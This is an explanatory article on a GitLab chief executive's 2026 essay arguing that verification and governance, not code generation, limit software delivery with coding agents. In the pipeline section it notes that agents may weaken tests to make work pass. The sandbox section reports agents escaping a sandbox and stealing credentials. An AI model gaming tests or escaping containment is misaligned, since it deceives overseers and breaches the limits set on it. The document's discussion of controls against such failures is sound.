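# "When code is abundant": the GitLab chief executive's argument that trust is the new bottleneck in software

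## The essay and how software changes reach users

Bill Staples, GitLab's chief executive, published the essay *When code is abundant* on the company's website on 24 August 2026. It is addressed to enterprises that have begun to hand software tasks to coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out the tasks themselves. He argues that AI has made code cheap to produce, but establishing that the code can be trusted is still expensive, so trust now limits how fast a company can deliver good software. He concludes that companies need to own a durable layer of context, verification and governance that surrounds their agents and does not depend on any one model supplier.

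Context here means the knowledge of an organisation's code, systems, past decisions and aims that an agent needs to make a useful change. Verification means establishing that a change is correct and secure and does what someone intended. Governance covers the rules on who or what may act, which approvals a change needs and what must be recorded. Staples also wants companies to keep evidence of how each change came about, who or what checked it, and how it behaved afterwards.

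Most of that concerns what happens to code after someone writes it, and a lot happens even to a very small change.

### From a request to a release

Suppose an online shop's payment form charges customers twice if they click the "Pay" button twice. A support worker hears the complaints and files an issue, a short written record of the problem. A product manager, who decides what the team works on, moves the issue up the list and writes that the second click should do nothing.

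A developer takes on the issue. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that preserves every version of every file, and the developer starts a separate line of work there so the main code doesn't change yet. The visible fix is a few lines that disable the button after the first click. A careful developer will also change the server code, since a bad connection can cause the same payment to be sent twice after a single click, and add a test, a small program that submits one payment twice and reports a failure if it finds two charges.

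To get the fix into the main code, the developer opens a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. This is a set of proposed code changes that others can check before they are added. It shows the "diff", the lines the developer added and removed, along with an explanation of why.

Opening the pull request starts the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and scans each proposed change. A server builds the whole application with the new code in it. It then runs the double-payment test and all the older tests, in case the fix has broken something elsewhere. It also runs a linter, a program that enforces the team's rules on how code should look. Many of these checks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same result. If one fails, the developer corrects the code and the pipeline runs again. GitLab gives the example of an agent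 whose change failed because the team had recently added a linter rule that the agent had no information about.

Meanwhile, a second developer reads the diff. This human review covers questions that no one has written a test for, such as whether the fix also blocks customers who want to buy the same thing twice, and whether whoever opens the file next year will understand it. The reviewer leaves comments, the author revises, and the pipeline runs again. Much of the elapsed time is spent waiting. Thorsten Ball, a developer at Amp, which makes a coding agent, described in *Joy & Curiosity #105* in November 2026 hearing from people at other companies who have ten pull requests open at once and keep updating them while they wait for approval.

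Security scanners search the change for passwords left in the code and for patterns that attackers know how to exploit. They also check its dependencies, the packages of outside code the application relies on, against lists of known weaknesses or of packages the company allows. In many companies these scans run in the CI pipeline, but someone still has to separate real findings from false alarms, and a security specialist may also review changes to payment code.

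Next, a person with authority over the payment code approves the change. A regulated company may require a second approval, and the platform records the approvers' names. Once the change has passed its checks and approvals, someone merges it into the main code, and it counts as an accepted change.

Customers still see the old form until the team releases the new version, which means putting it on the production servers that real users reach. Teams often do this behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new behaviour on for a chosen share of users. In *Non-Linear Productivity*, a page of GitLab's staff handbook, the engineering department lists what surrounds a change once the code exists, including trial comparisons between versions and plans for rolling the change out and back. The department places the bottleneck in those steps and, at GitLab itself, in the time that review takes.

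GitLab (2026) describes one such release, in which a team was replacing the company's rate limits, the caps on how often a user may do something such as sign in or post a comment. On 4 May 2026 the team switched five heavily used limits to the new system in steps of 1%, 10% and 50%, and went to 100% the next day. The old and new systems agreed on every limit, but a rollout can go smoothly simply because nothing has yet triggered the new code. Bob Van Landuyt, one of the engineers, suspected that the systems agreed only because there was so little traffic, and looked for a way to generate requests that would exceed a limit.

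### What a coding agent does

The earlier kind of AI coding tool suggests lines of code. A developer types the start of a function, the tool predicts the rest, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. People still do everything else in the story of the payment form, including finding the right file, running the tests and working out why they failed.

A coding agent is given the issue directly. Its language model chooses an action, such as searching the repository for the payment form. The surrounding software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. The agent continues reading files, editing code and running commands until it finishes or gets stuck. When the double-payment test fails, the model uses the error message in its next attempt, without a developer having to copy it across.

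People can set how much a coding agent does without supervision. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which it can read the code but not change it. According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle), the engineer asks for a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will show it is correct, then corrects the plan before any editing starts. In "auto mode", the agent then applies its edits without asking permission for each one.

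Agents also tend to change more than a suggestion tool could. *Why writing software has become dangerous today*, a June 2026 column in SC Media, describes asking an agent for a feature and getting new dependencies, altered configuration files and new connections between systems within minutes. Even if the feature works perfectly, the developer has more new software to account for than one person could realistically review.

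By late 2026 agents could work at nearly every step between the issue and the release. GitLab's *Built for the agentic engineering era* (2026) describes the agents GitLab sells, which pick up a well-defined issue, open a merge request, review it against the team's rules and respond to comments. If a pipeline fails, they work out whether to fix the code or just run the pipeline again. At Amp, agents also put changes into production, watch the rollout, read the logs, turn on feature flags and investigate database problems. Ball says they can do everything Ball can except write to the database.

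Some large companies already merge many code changes written by AI agents. GitLab's essay cites Stripe and Spotify. Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,000 pull requests a week that are written entirely by its in-house agents and reviewed by people. Spotify, the music service, has merged over 1,500 AI-generated pull requests in total. Staples cautions that both companies have unusually capable engineers, and that their experience doesn't prove every company will soon work the same way.

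In the rate-limit project, three GitLab employees and a handful of agents set out to merge two old systems, one of which had 121 limits. The agents read the background material, drafted specifications, made well-bounded changes, wrote tests and gave merge requests a first review. The employees remained responsible for the scope, architecture, rollout and final review. Every specification and merge request had to pass an "adversarial" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses, and a person had to step in if two rounds didn't produce a resolution. By the end, GitLab counted 14 specifications and a little over 30 merge requests in the shared code library. The employee who wrote the account concluded that the team, the procedure and the ability to observe the system had mattered more than the agents.

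Developers' experience with coding agents varies widely between workplaces. Ball contrasts developers who have barely tried the newest models and think agents cannot write code with others who use agents constantly and rate them above human programmers. Some developers work under a spending cap of $50 a week. Ball's company makes an agent, so it is probably among the heaviest users.

### GitLab and its chief executive

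GitLab sells a single platform on which software teams write, test, secure and deploy code. A shop that used GitLab could keep everything in one product, including the issue about the payment form, the repository, the merge request, the pipeline, the scan and the record of approvals. International Business Times' *GitLab Stock Rockets After Historic Quarter* names Microsoft's GitHub as a competitor. GitLab (2026) reported more than 70 million registered users in December, and revenue of $293.6 million for the quarter that ended on 31 October, up 20.2% from a year earlier.

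GitLab charges customers mainly per user, or "seat", and has added charges for the work that agents do. According to MarketBeat's *What GitLab (GTLB) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, seats still account for most of the growth in recurring revenue. On the same call, Staples said the number of merge requests created on GitLab.com was growing by nearly 100% a year, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

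In *CEO*, a handbook page for colleagues, Staples calls his job the climax of nearly 30 years of serving developers. He argues in the essay for something his company sells, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in May that GitLab has a strong incentive to believe that agents will make software engineering grow.

### From board memo to essay

Staples dates the idea to January 2026, when he returned from the holidays convinced that language models could now produce useful code reliably and cheaply enough to change the economics of software. He made the argument in a memo to GitLab's board. Others were reaching a similar view. In February Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, told Techzine for its article *What’s wrong (and right) with AI coding agents* that the bottleneck had moved from developing code to trusting it.

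GitLab (2026) published the first version of the argument on 11 May in "GitLab Act 2", a letter from Staples to customers and investors that also announced a restructuring. The letter's first "core belief" was that machines will build software and people will direct them. Staples wrote that the cost and time of producing software were collapsing, and he expected demand for software to grow as a result.

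On 10 June, at a customer event called Transcend, GitLab showed the first products to follow from the letter. They were a version of its code store rebuilt for thousands of agents working at once; Orbit, a searchable map of a company's code and its history; and controls that record which agent did what and under which policy. The rebuilt store and the controls were in private beta, open only to selected customers, and Orbit was in public beta.

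Anthropic's playbook, published on 21 August, opens with the claim that code is no longer the bottleneck. Staples quoted the claim in his essay three days later, agreed with it, and asked what becomes scarce instead.

By early September GitLab's engineering department had written the argument into its handbook as the reasoning behind a productivity programme. The programme's most important measure is the time from when an author marks a merge request as ready to when it merges. GitLab expects its engineers to spend more time on review in the short term, and accepts this in order to reach a process that runs without people. On 1 December Staples repeated the argument to investors alongside the quarterly results.

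People disagree on three questions. The first is whether generating more code produces more working software. In CXOTalk's *Intelligent Orchestration*, an interview, Staples himself described an "AI paradox" in which teams produce code faster while overall delivery slows. The second is how much of the checking machines can do. Ball lets agents handle the whole route to production. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that people no longer need to read every line, but that each change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. The third is who should own the controls and the knowledge that builds up around the agents. Staples says the organisation using the agents should, whichever company supplies the model. GitLab and Anthropic are both selling to such organisations.

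## Staples's argument that trust becomes the scarce resource

Staples begins by saying that for sixty years, software engineers have organised their work around one fact: "Code is precious." Code was expensive because few people can understand a complicated system well enough to turn what a business wants into software that works. It was fragile because a small mistake could do enormous damage. Systems also grew more complicated faster than any one person could keep up.

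Staples treats many of the software industry's habits as responses to how expensive software has been to write. Companies keep old systems because replacing them is risky, and build bridges between those systems and newer technology. Technical debt, meaning shortcuts and outdated designs that make later changes harder, survives for years because fixing it competes with customers' immediate needs. In his account, reviews, approvals, release gates, security checks and increasingly elaborate tests mostly exist to protect something that cost a lot to make and would cost even more to get wrong. He also counts the software that was never written, because for every idea on a company's roadmap, many more were dropped for lack of engineers' time.

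When code is cheap to generate, some of this is no longer necessary. A company can rebuild a system once that costs less than bridging to it for another few years, and it can try many ideas instead of backing only the safest. A team that expects to lose six weeks if it misreads a requirement will plan very carefully, but if a version takes an afternoon, the team can build one to check that it understood the requirement.

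Reviews and approvals are a harder case. Staples explains them by saying that code was expensive to write and expensive to get wrong, but only the writing has become cheaper. If a faulty payment form charges customers twice, the shop owes the same refunds whether a developer spent two days on the form or an agent spent two minutes.

Some approvals also never had much to do with how hard code was to produce. GitLab's *Own your controls and evidence* advises teams to ask of any control, "required by what?" The answer may be a regulation, a contract with one customer, or a convention left by an earlier auditor. Only the convention gets dropped when someone questions it. A team may have to keep a rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, but it can change the weekly meeting where those approvals happen.

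In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), by contrast, sees code review less as a way to catch bugs than as a way to steer the code base in a good direction and one of the ways the people working on a system communicate. If he is right, a team that drops review because code has become easy to replace will lose both benefits, since neither depends on code being hard to replace.

### A comparison with compilers

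Staples compares language models with earlier inventions that made programming easier. Programmers once wrote instructions in numeric machine code. Assembly language replaced the numbers with readable names, and high-level languages let people write code that was much closer to how they think about a problem, which a program called a compiler translated for the machine. Each layer made one problem far easier and exposed a harder one. Staples says nobody misses writing assembly by hand, because programmers got bigger problems to work on.

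Staples limits the comparison between compilers and language models to economics, since both reduce the human labour needed to turn an intention into a running program. A compiler is deterministic and follows defined rules, whereas a language model works by probability and may turn the same request into different code on different days.

That limit matters more than he acknowledges. Programmers stopped reading compiler output because they could rely on it, so compilers made machine code easy to trust as well as easy to produce. Language models have so far reduced the work of producing code much more than the work of establishing that it can be trusted, and Staples's argument depends on that difference. If checking code became as easy as generating it, the scarcity he describes would disappear.

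Staples's central distinction is between code and good software. A model can write an implementation much faster than a person can, but the code may still be wrong, insecure, slow, in breach of some rule, hard to maintain, or not what the business intended. For example, an agent might fix the shop's payment form but, to help with debugging, write every customer's card number to a log file. The form would work and the double-payment test would pass, but the shop would have a serious security problem that the test wasn't designed to detect.

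GitLab's own engineering department gives less weight to one item on that list. In its handbook, the department says it expects syntax to matter less over time. Agents may write code that looks badly organised to a human, but agents will also read and change it. The department notes that some reviewers still focus on syntax and organisation. Dropping those checks would make reviews less work, but the company would depend more on agents to understand its code.

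Kent Beck makes a diagnosis similar to Staples's in *Trust Is the Binding Constraint* (2026), after two years of working towards it in his newsletter. Teams accumulate code faster than trust, he writes, and that gap makes projects fail. But for Beck, trust comes from collaborative practices such as testing, working in pairs, review and building shared understanding, and he thinks developers working alone with AI are giving those practices up. He also claims that the trustworthiness of code falls with the square of the size of the change. Taken literally, a change ten times as large would be a hundred times less trustworthy. The claim is best read as a rule of thumb, but it suggests an easy remedy, which is to have agents submit small changes.

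### Turning lessons into tests and policies

Abundant code could also help produce trust. Staples points out that much of what an engineering organisation learns never gets into its software. One engineer knows which service breaks easily, another remembers why a deployment failed three years ago, and the company loses that knowledge when they leave.

Writing tests and automated rules used to take scarce time away from writing features. Now that this work takes less time, Staples argues, companies can turn much more of their experience into a form that a machine can run. A failure in production becomes a regression test, which checks every later change for the same fault. A security incident becomes a policy, a performance requirement becomes an automatic limit, and a legal duty becomes a continuous check. People can inspect and revise these, which they cannot do with a colleague's memory.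 This is one reason he thinks abundant code could raise quality as well as volume.

Staples concedes that some lessons won't convert into policies or tests, that policies can be wrong, and that a test can keep enforcing an assumption that is out of date. For example, the shop might add a test that rejects two identical payments within a minute. That works well until it starts selling gift cards and people buy two in a row.

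Other writers doubt that the most useful knowledge is available to write down. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, says that a developer who wanted to change another's storage code used to have to read it, ask questions and perhaps talk to a third team that depended on it. Ronacher says much of that slowness was waste, but some of it was how developers passed on their understanding of the system and found out whether they still agreed about it. John Cutler, writing as cutlefish in *TBM 450*, thinks "the bottleneck has moved" is far too simple for the same reason. The old bottleneck also forced people to stop and ask whether the work was worth doing and whether they had understood the customer. Tests can preserve answers only to questions that someone had time to ask.

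### What an accepted change costs

To express trust in monetary terms, Staples proposes measuring the cost per accepted change instead of per line of code. This cost includes code generation, environment setup, context, verification, review, remediation (fixing what the checks find) and governance. It also includes rejected attempts, because the company paid to write and check them.

In its simplest form, the calculation is the cost of writing and checking one attempt, divided by the share of attempts the company accepts. The figures below are invented.

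| | Writing one attempt | Checking one attempt | Share accepted | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $400 | $100 | 90% | $556 |
| By agent | $5 | $100 | 50% | $210 |
| By agent, writing ten times cheaper | $0.50 | $100 | 50% | $201 |
| By agent, checking at half the price | $5 | $50 | 50% | $110 |

Although the agent's attempts fail much more often than the developer's, each accepted change still costs less than half as much. But checking now makes up 95% of that cost. A model that writes code for a tenth of the price would save the company only 4%, whereas halving the cost of checking would save 48%. If the agent got more attempts right, so that the company accepted 75% of them, the cost of each accepted change would fall to $140.

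By the same figures, a cheaper change need not mean faster delivery. Suppose the company's reviewers have time for ten reviews a day. Nine changes would get through if developers wrote them, but only five if the agent did. Using the agent would save the company money on every change, but it would finish fewer changes unless its developers had been writing too few to keep the reviewers busy.

The example assumes that a bad attempt costs as much to check as a good one, which is often untrue. If the CI pipeline costs $2 a run and rejects every bad attempt before a person looks at it, the company pays for two attempts, two pipeline runs and one human check, or $114 in all. This is why automated checks are valuable in Staples's scheme, though few pipelines catch everything.

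Companies can also measure the wrong thing. GitLab's *Measure software factory performance* says there is no single accepted formula, and offers a practical definition that divides the cost of models, computing and tools by the number of accepted tasks. If the $100 of checking is all human time, that definition gives $10 per accepted change and leaves out the other $200. But GitLab also tells companies to state which costs they include and to track human effort alongside them, because a team can cut its spending on models while passing more work to reviewers.

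Even if the figure includes every cost, a company can improve it by lowering its standards. If the reviewers in the example approved 90% of the agent's attempts with little scrutiny, the cost per accepted change would fall to $117, but the faults would reach customers. Suppose one in fifty accepted changes then caused a $5,000 incident. That would add $100 to the true cost of each change, and a company that counted costs only up to the merge would miss it. The measure should therefore be paired with another, such as the share of releases that fail.

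Governance can account for much of the cost of software in regulated industries. Waydev's *Cost per accepted change is the right unit* (2026) reports a comment under Staples's essay from an engineering leader at Airbus, who said that in these industries the audit may cost more than generating the code did. Waydev sells software that measures engineering teams, so it has a commercial reason to favor a metric that most companies cannot yet calculate.

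### Why faster coding moves the queue

Staples writes that generating code ten times faster doesn't make a company ten times faster if its pipelines, reviews and verification stay the same, because work then queues somewhere else. He takes this from the theory of constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in the 1980s with factories in mind. A chain of steps can produce no more than its slowest step allows, so speeding up any other step only creates a pile of unfinished work. Once a manager has sped up the slowest step, another becomes the slowest, and the manager has to find that one.

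Suppose a team's developers write five changes a day and its reviewers can check ten, so the team finishes five. If agents raise the number written to fifty, the team finishes ten, and forty more unreviewed changes pile up every day. The team writes ten times as many changes but finishes only twice as many, and writing even more will not increase the number it finishes.

Amdahl's law concerns the time one piece of work takes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed it in the 1960s to show how little a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Suppose coding takes 20% of the time and an agent does it ten times faster. Coding then takes 2% of the original time and the rest still takes 80%, so the whole takes 82%, an overall speed-up of 1.22 times. Even if coding took no time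 at all, the remaining 80% would limit the speed-up to 1.25 times.

Manav Khurana, GitLab's chief product and marketing officer, used the same example in an interview with iTnews, but mistakenly gave 1.25 as the result of the tenfold speed-up. The error has little effect on the argument, and the share of time spent coding matters more. Khurana put coding at about 52 minutes a day, or 11% of an eight-hour day. At that share, even infinitely fast coding would make the work as a whole only 1.12 times as fast.

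Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, which may not be true with coding agents. A company can run many agents at once, so it may finish many more changes even if each one takes nearly as long as before. But all those changes go to the same reviewers, so the remaining 80% of the work can get slower.

The size of the slowdown depends on how close the reviewers are to their limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team's reviewers act as a single queue and can check ten changes in an eight-hour day, so an average review takes 48 minutes. Changes arrive at random times, and some take longer to check than others. In the standard formula for a simple queue like this, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use.

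| Changes arriving per day | Capacity in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 48 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 3.2 working hours |
| 9 | 90% | 7.2 working hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 15.2 working hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 working days |

From the first row to the last, the number of changes roughly doubles, but the wait becomes almost a hundred times longer. Reviewers with spare time can catch up after a busy morning. Reviewers at 99% of capacity rarely can, and they can't save idle time for later. With twelve arrivals a day, the wait has no stable average because the backlog grows by two changes a day unless the team intervenes.

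It is realistic to plan for a doubling, since MarketBeat reported that merge requests on GitLab.com were roughly doubling each year. CircleCI's figures, which Thoughtworks discusses, also show signs of the pile-up. At the median team, activity on separate lines of work rose 15% while activity on the main code fell 7%.

Waits fall just as steeply when a team adds capacity. If the team with 9.5 arrivals a day raised its reviewing capacity from ten to twelve, the average wait would drop from 15.2 hours to about 2.5. Staples wants companies to focus on increasing this capacity and thinks too many are preoccupied with choosing the best coding model. He says a CI pipeline that takes 30 minutes will hold them back whichever model they use.

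This arithmetic doesn't identify the slowest step in a particular company, which may not be verification. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* proposes counting the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If there are many, neither coding nor review is holding the team up. By Octopus Deploy's count, 92% of teams release changes in batches, so for them the delay comes later, perhaps from a manual test or a change approval board. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software and has an interest in that answer, but the test is sensible. It also reveals a delay that cost per accepted change leaves out, because that measure treats a change as finished when it merges, even if it then waits three weeks for a release.

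### Three modes of development

Staples expects companies to work in three modes at once for a long time, whereas many accounts of AI adoption describe a single journey from traditional development to full autonomy. He had set out his prediction in GitLab's May letter, which compared the situation to the cloud era, when large companies ended up running a mixture of old and new systems and found it painful.

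In human-controlled legacy, people remain largely in charge of the systems until someone retires or rewrites them. These systems have undocumented dependencies, and much of the knowledge of how to run them is in employees' heads. In agent-accelerated development, people keep control while agents help with writing, testing, migration, review, documentation and security analysis. Staples places most of today's enterprise development in this category and expects much of the near-term economic value to come from it. In autonomous development, agents run the whole cycle of writing, testing and correcting code, while people set the aims and limits and oversee the work.

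He offers three questions for deciding where a system belongs. The table applies them to three imaginary systems at the online shop.

| System | Can an agent make a useful change with the context it has? | Can someone verify the change without reading every line? | If the change is wrong, what catches it? | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse stock program from the 1990s | Rarely, because two employees know how it fits together and have never written it down | No, because it has few tests | An employee, when the shelves don't match the records | Human-controlled legacy |
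| Payment form | Yes | Only partly | Tests for known faults, a reviewer for the rest | Agent-accelerated |
| Tool that resizes product photos | Yes | Yes, by comparing its output with a large set of correct images | The system itself, which restores the previous version | Autonomous |

The more the answers depend on people, the closer a system stays to human control, however capable the model is. A better model wouldn't bring the warehouse program much closer to autonomy, since the missing information is known to two people and isn't written down. Staples also judges projects by whether the work can run safely as a closed loop, and rejects the common division between new and old ones. An old photo tool with excellent tests may therefore be a better candidate for autonomy than a new payment system.

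He sees the middle mode as useful in itself, not just as a step towards autonomy. He suggests that one of the most valuable uses of agents may be modernising old systems where the work used to cost more than it was worth. He was more pessimistic in his May letter, where he said that rewriting most of the trillions of lines of code that businesses run on is too risky and expensive to justify. The two positions are compatible if agents make some rewrites worthwhile but leave most of the old code in place, though Staples doesn't estimate how much code would be worth rewriting.

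Waydev proposes a measurement for each of his questions. For the first, a company can count how often an agent's change merges without revision. For the second, it can measure the share of changes that pass automated checks, and for the third it can compare the faults caught before merging with those that reached production. A system's place can change under these measurements. A program that needed close human control last quarter may be ready for more help from agents once somebody has improved its tests. The count of first-time merges needs care, though, because it also rises when reviewers get tired and stop objecting.

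Staples warns that forcing every system into full autonomy too early could be among the most expensive mistakes a company makes in this period. If an agent changed the warehouse program without supervision, for example, no one would catch a mistake until the wrong goods had gone out. By then the agent could have made dozens more changes, any of which might build on the mistake, so undoing it would take more than restoring one old file.

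GitLab's engineering department wants to take people out of the loop, and its handbook lists what it would need to do this safely. The company must be able to release a change within minutes to a defined group of customers without affecting anyone else. The department says this will require new tools and a different architecture, and will take time. It sums up Staples's position as autonomy that is "governed rather than granted", meaning that the agent may be creative within limits set by the surrounding system.

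### What people still do, and where to start

Staples expects that as implementation gets easier, product managers, designers and others who never wrote code will produce working software. In GitLab's essay, people focus their expertise on deciding what the software is for, designing its architecture, setting limits, handling exceptions and judging whether the result meets the business need. Staples gave a similar list in his May letter and added that engineers who can solve deep technical problems will be among the scarcest people in the market.

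The judgement he leaves to people is also hard to speed up. If agents help a designer produce ten versions of a checkout page in a morning, someone still has to decide which one the shop should use, and may need to watch customers use several of them first. That decision could become another point where work has to wait.

Staples's practical advice for the next ninety days begins with measurement. He says companies should track the time between generating a change and accepting it, then break that time down into time spent on the environment, CI, review, remediation and governance. He predicts that most teams will find generation is already a small part of the total.

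Suppose an agent writes the fix for the payment form in six minutes. Preparing an environment takes four minutes, and two runs of the pipeline take an hour. The change then waits 15 hours for a reviewer, who spends 48 minutes on it and asks for a correction that takes the agent eight minutes. Final approval takes another four hours, so the change is ready to merge 21 working hours after the agent first finished it. Writing the code, including the correction, takes 14 minutes, or about one per cent of the total time, so a model that was twice as fast would save seven minutes.

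That record tracks the shop's time but not its spending. The 15 hours in the queue take none of the reviewer's time, so hiring another reviewer might shorten the delay a great deal while making each accepted change more expensive. A company that follows the advice will need figures for both time and money before it decides what to fix.

Collecting the times takes some work. Waydev lists the records a company needs for every change, including when the change's environment was ready, when each review started and finished, how many rounds of correction the change went through and how long it waited at each approval. Most companies already have this information scattered across their code history, pipelines and incident reports, but according to Waydev, almost none have brought it together.

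Waydev reports that Staples ends the essay by saying the profession has spent sixty years guarding something scarce and will have to spend the next ten governing something plentiful, which he considers a better problem. By 1 December, when GitLab published its quarterly results, he was also presenting GitLab as a product for that governing, saying that customers were consolidating on it as the foundation for a "governed software factory".

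## The layer Staples proposes around coding agents

In GitLab's essay, Staples describes a layer with four parts: context, verification, governance and evidence. GitLab sells its version as the "governed software factory", a set of connected tools that people and agents use to build, check and release software under the same rules.

GitLab's product page *Governed Software Factory* contrasts this with a "shadow factory", where agents borrow developers' personal credentials, each tool has its own rules, and nobody can trace a change from the original request to production. The page is a sales pitch, but companies often do have several tools to control. GitLab's *エージェント型エンジニアリング時代のプラットフォーム* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 developers and technical leaders in which 91% of organisations used at least two AI coding tools.

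### A map of the company's software

GitLab supplies context through Orbit, a graph that stores items such as code, issues, merge requests, pipelines, deployments and security findings, and the links between them. Orbit updates the links as teams change their software.

Suppose an agent is about to change the server code that takes the online shop's payments. A text search of the repository will find the files that mention the payment function. It will miss the shop's mobile app if the app's code is in another repository, and it won't show which team looks after the app. With Orbit, the agent can follow links from the payment function to the services that use it, the last merge request that changed it and the people responsible.

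Agents on GitLab's own Duo Agent Platform can query Orbit directly. Outside agents such as Claude Code connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data. The agent sends a question and gets back one limited answer, so it doesn't have to load every file that might be relevant.

GitLab gives examples from companies that tried Orbit before its full release. A single query can list every production service that contains a vulnerable component, the merge request that introduced it and the team that owns each service. One company answered a question about security coverage across 34 million items in seven minutes, down from half a day with its previous method. A financial services company traced failures in its build system to one CI job that failed half the time.

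According to GitLab (2026), an agent sees only what its user can see. This protects confidential projects but can make answers incomplete. If the developer who started the agent can't access the warehouse stock program, the results of a query about what depends on the payment code may omit that program, and the agent may then break it when it changes the payment code.

Orbit also depends on what people have recorded. It can show that the warehouse program exists and who last changed it, but the two employees who know how its parts work together would still have to write that down.

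### GitLab's test figures for Orbit

GitLab's most striking claim for Orbit is that agents needed up to 45 times fewer retries when they used it. GitLab first applied that figure to hallucinations, or false statements. In June, GitLab (2026) reported from internal testing that agents with Orbit produced up to 45 times fewer hallucinations, responded up to 11 times faster and used up to 4.5 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for).

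By October GitLab was using the figure of 45 for retries. On 13 October it said that the same task in Claude Code had needed up to 45 times fewer retries with Orbit. On 29 October it used both versions of the figure. In a blog post, GitLab (2026) counted retries on the same tasks with the same model, while in a press release GitLab (2026) counted hallucinations, "leading to fewer retries". The two counts can differ, because an agent may retry when a server is down, and a false statement that nobody notices may not lead to a retry.

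Neither the press release nor the 13 October post lists the tasks, the number of runs or how many retries the agent needed without Orbit. "Up to" means the figure is the best result, and a typical result could be much lower.

The two October figures probably don't describe the same run. If an agent retried 45 times without Orbit and once with it, it made 46 attempts without Orbit and two with it. For its total token use to fall by a factor of only 4.5, each attempt with Orbit would have to use about five times as many tokens, but GitLab says Orbit reduces what an agent has to load.

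Savings on tokens alone wouldn't lower the cost per accepted change much. In the invented example from the previous section, an agent's accepted change cost $210, including $10 for writing. If Orbit cut the cost of writing by a factor of 4.5, the total would fall to $202. If it instead helped the agent get more attempts right, raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 60%, the total would fall to $175. The acceptance rate is therefore the more useful figure, and GitLab's headline results don't include it.

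Compare the Market, a British price comparison company and GitLab customer, tested four ways of giving context to an AI code reviewer on 79 real merge requests. With Orbit, the reviewer matched about 70% of the comments it was expected to make on particular lines, compared with about 58% with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for text that looks relevant and adds it to the model's prompt. GitLab says the comparison used the same prompts and the same model.

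The reviewer with RAG did worse than one with no added context, so the wrong context can be harmful, and Orbit's advantage over no added context was less than about 12 percentage points. That could still be worthwhile, but it is much less dramatic than a factor of 45. The score covers the comments a reviewer should have made, so a company would also want to know how many unnecessary comments the reviewer added.

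More than 3,500 organisations had used Orbit by October, and their coding agents had run more than 280,000 queries. That is an average of about 80 queries per organisation since June, and an agent may make several during one task, so many of these organisations were probably still trying it out.

### The pipeline as the agent's working loop

GitLab's engineering department wants the pipeline to run development itself, in a loop of generating, building, testing, validating, reviewing and fixing code, instead of only checking finished changes.

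With the payment fix, the agent starts a new round to correct the server code when the double-payment test fails, and another when a reviewer comments that the fix blocks genuine repeat purchases. When the pipeline catches a bad attempt, nobody has to read it. But with a 30-minute pipeline, four rounds take two hours however quickly the model writes. One of GitLab's answers is a review command that authors can use to check and correct a change before they open a merge request. The department also wants agents to deal with pipelines that fail at random, and to find another approver when the first is unavailable.

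An agent that keeps working until the tests pass may weaken the tests instead of fixing the code. GitLab's central policies offer some protection. GitLab says in *マシンスピードのセキュリティ、すべての工程に統制を* (2026) that the author of a change, whether a person or an agent, can't alter or waive the controls that check it. This applies to the security scans, policies and approval gates that a company sets centrally. But a project's ordinary tests are usually in the same repository as its code, and agents are supposed to write and update them, so a reviewer still has to notice when an agent has changed a test and ask why.

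### What an agent may do

As GitLab (2026) pointed out in July, an agent can open a merge request, change the pipeline's settings and push new code, sometimes without anyone reviewing each step. A company has to decide which of these actions to allow.

The simplest approach is to give the agent a developer's access token, a digital key that lets software act as that person. The agent can then do everything the developer can, and the logs record its actions under the developer's name. GitLab instead gives the agent its own identity and combines it with the identity of the user who started the agent. Under this "composite identity", the agent can do only what both it and the user have permission to do.

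Suppose a developer on the payment team starts an agent that the shop also uses for other projects.

| Action | Developer's permission | Agent's permission | Can the agent do it for this developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a merge request for the payment form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the warehouse code | No | Yes | No |
| Release the payment form to customers | Yes | No | No |
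| Change the company's security policies | No | No | No |

The developer can't use the agent to read the warehouse code, although the agent could read it for a warehouse engineer. The agent also doesn't gain the power to release software when a developer who has that power starts it.

Composite identity doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. And if an administrator who can do anything starts an agent with equally broad permissions, composite identity hardly restricts the agent.

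Administrators can restrict agents further by limiting their tools. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a help page, describes three settings for each tool. "Always allow" lets the agent use the tool without asking, "always ask" makes the user approve each use, and "always deny" hides the tool from the agent. The settings apply to GitLab's chat and its extensions for code editors. For flows, which are multi-step agent workflows, enforcement depends on where the flow runs, so a rule that works in the chat may not work the same way elsewhere.

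GitLab also runs flows in a sandbox, a separate environment with limited access to the outside network, and destroys it when the task ends. If an agent deletes the wrong files there, the main code is unaffected.

Sandboxes can fail, though. GitLab's *Security at Machine Speed* lists a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where agents escaped from a sandbox, stole cloud credentials and moved into other systems. It also lists a March attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The attackers put malicious code into the scanner's releases and collected secrets from the pipelines that used it. GitLab's Secrets Manager is meant to limit this kind of damage by giving each pipeline job only the passwords and keys it needs.

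### Fixed limits and growing autonomy

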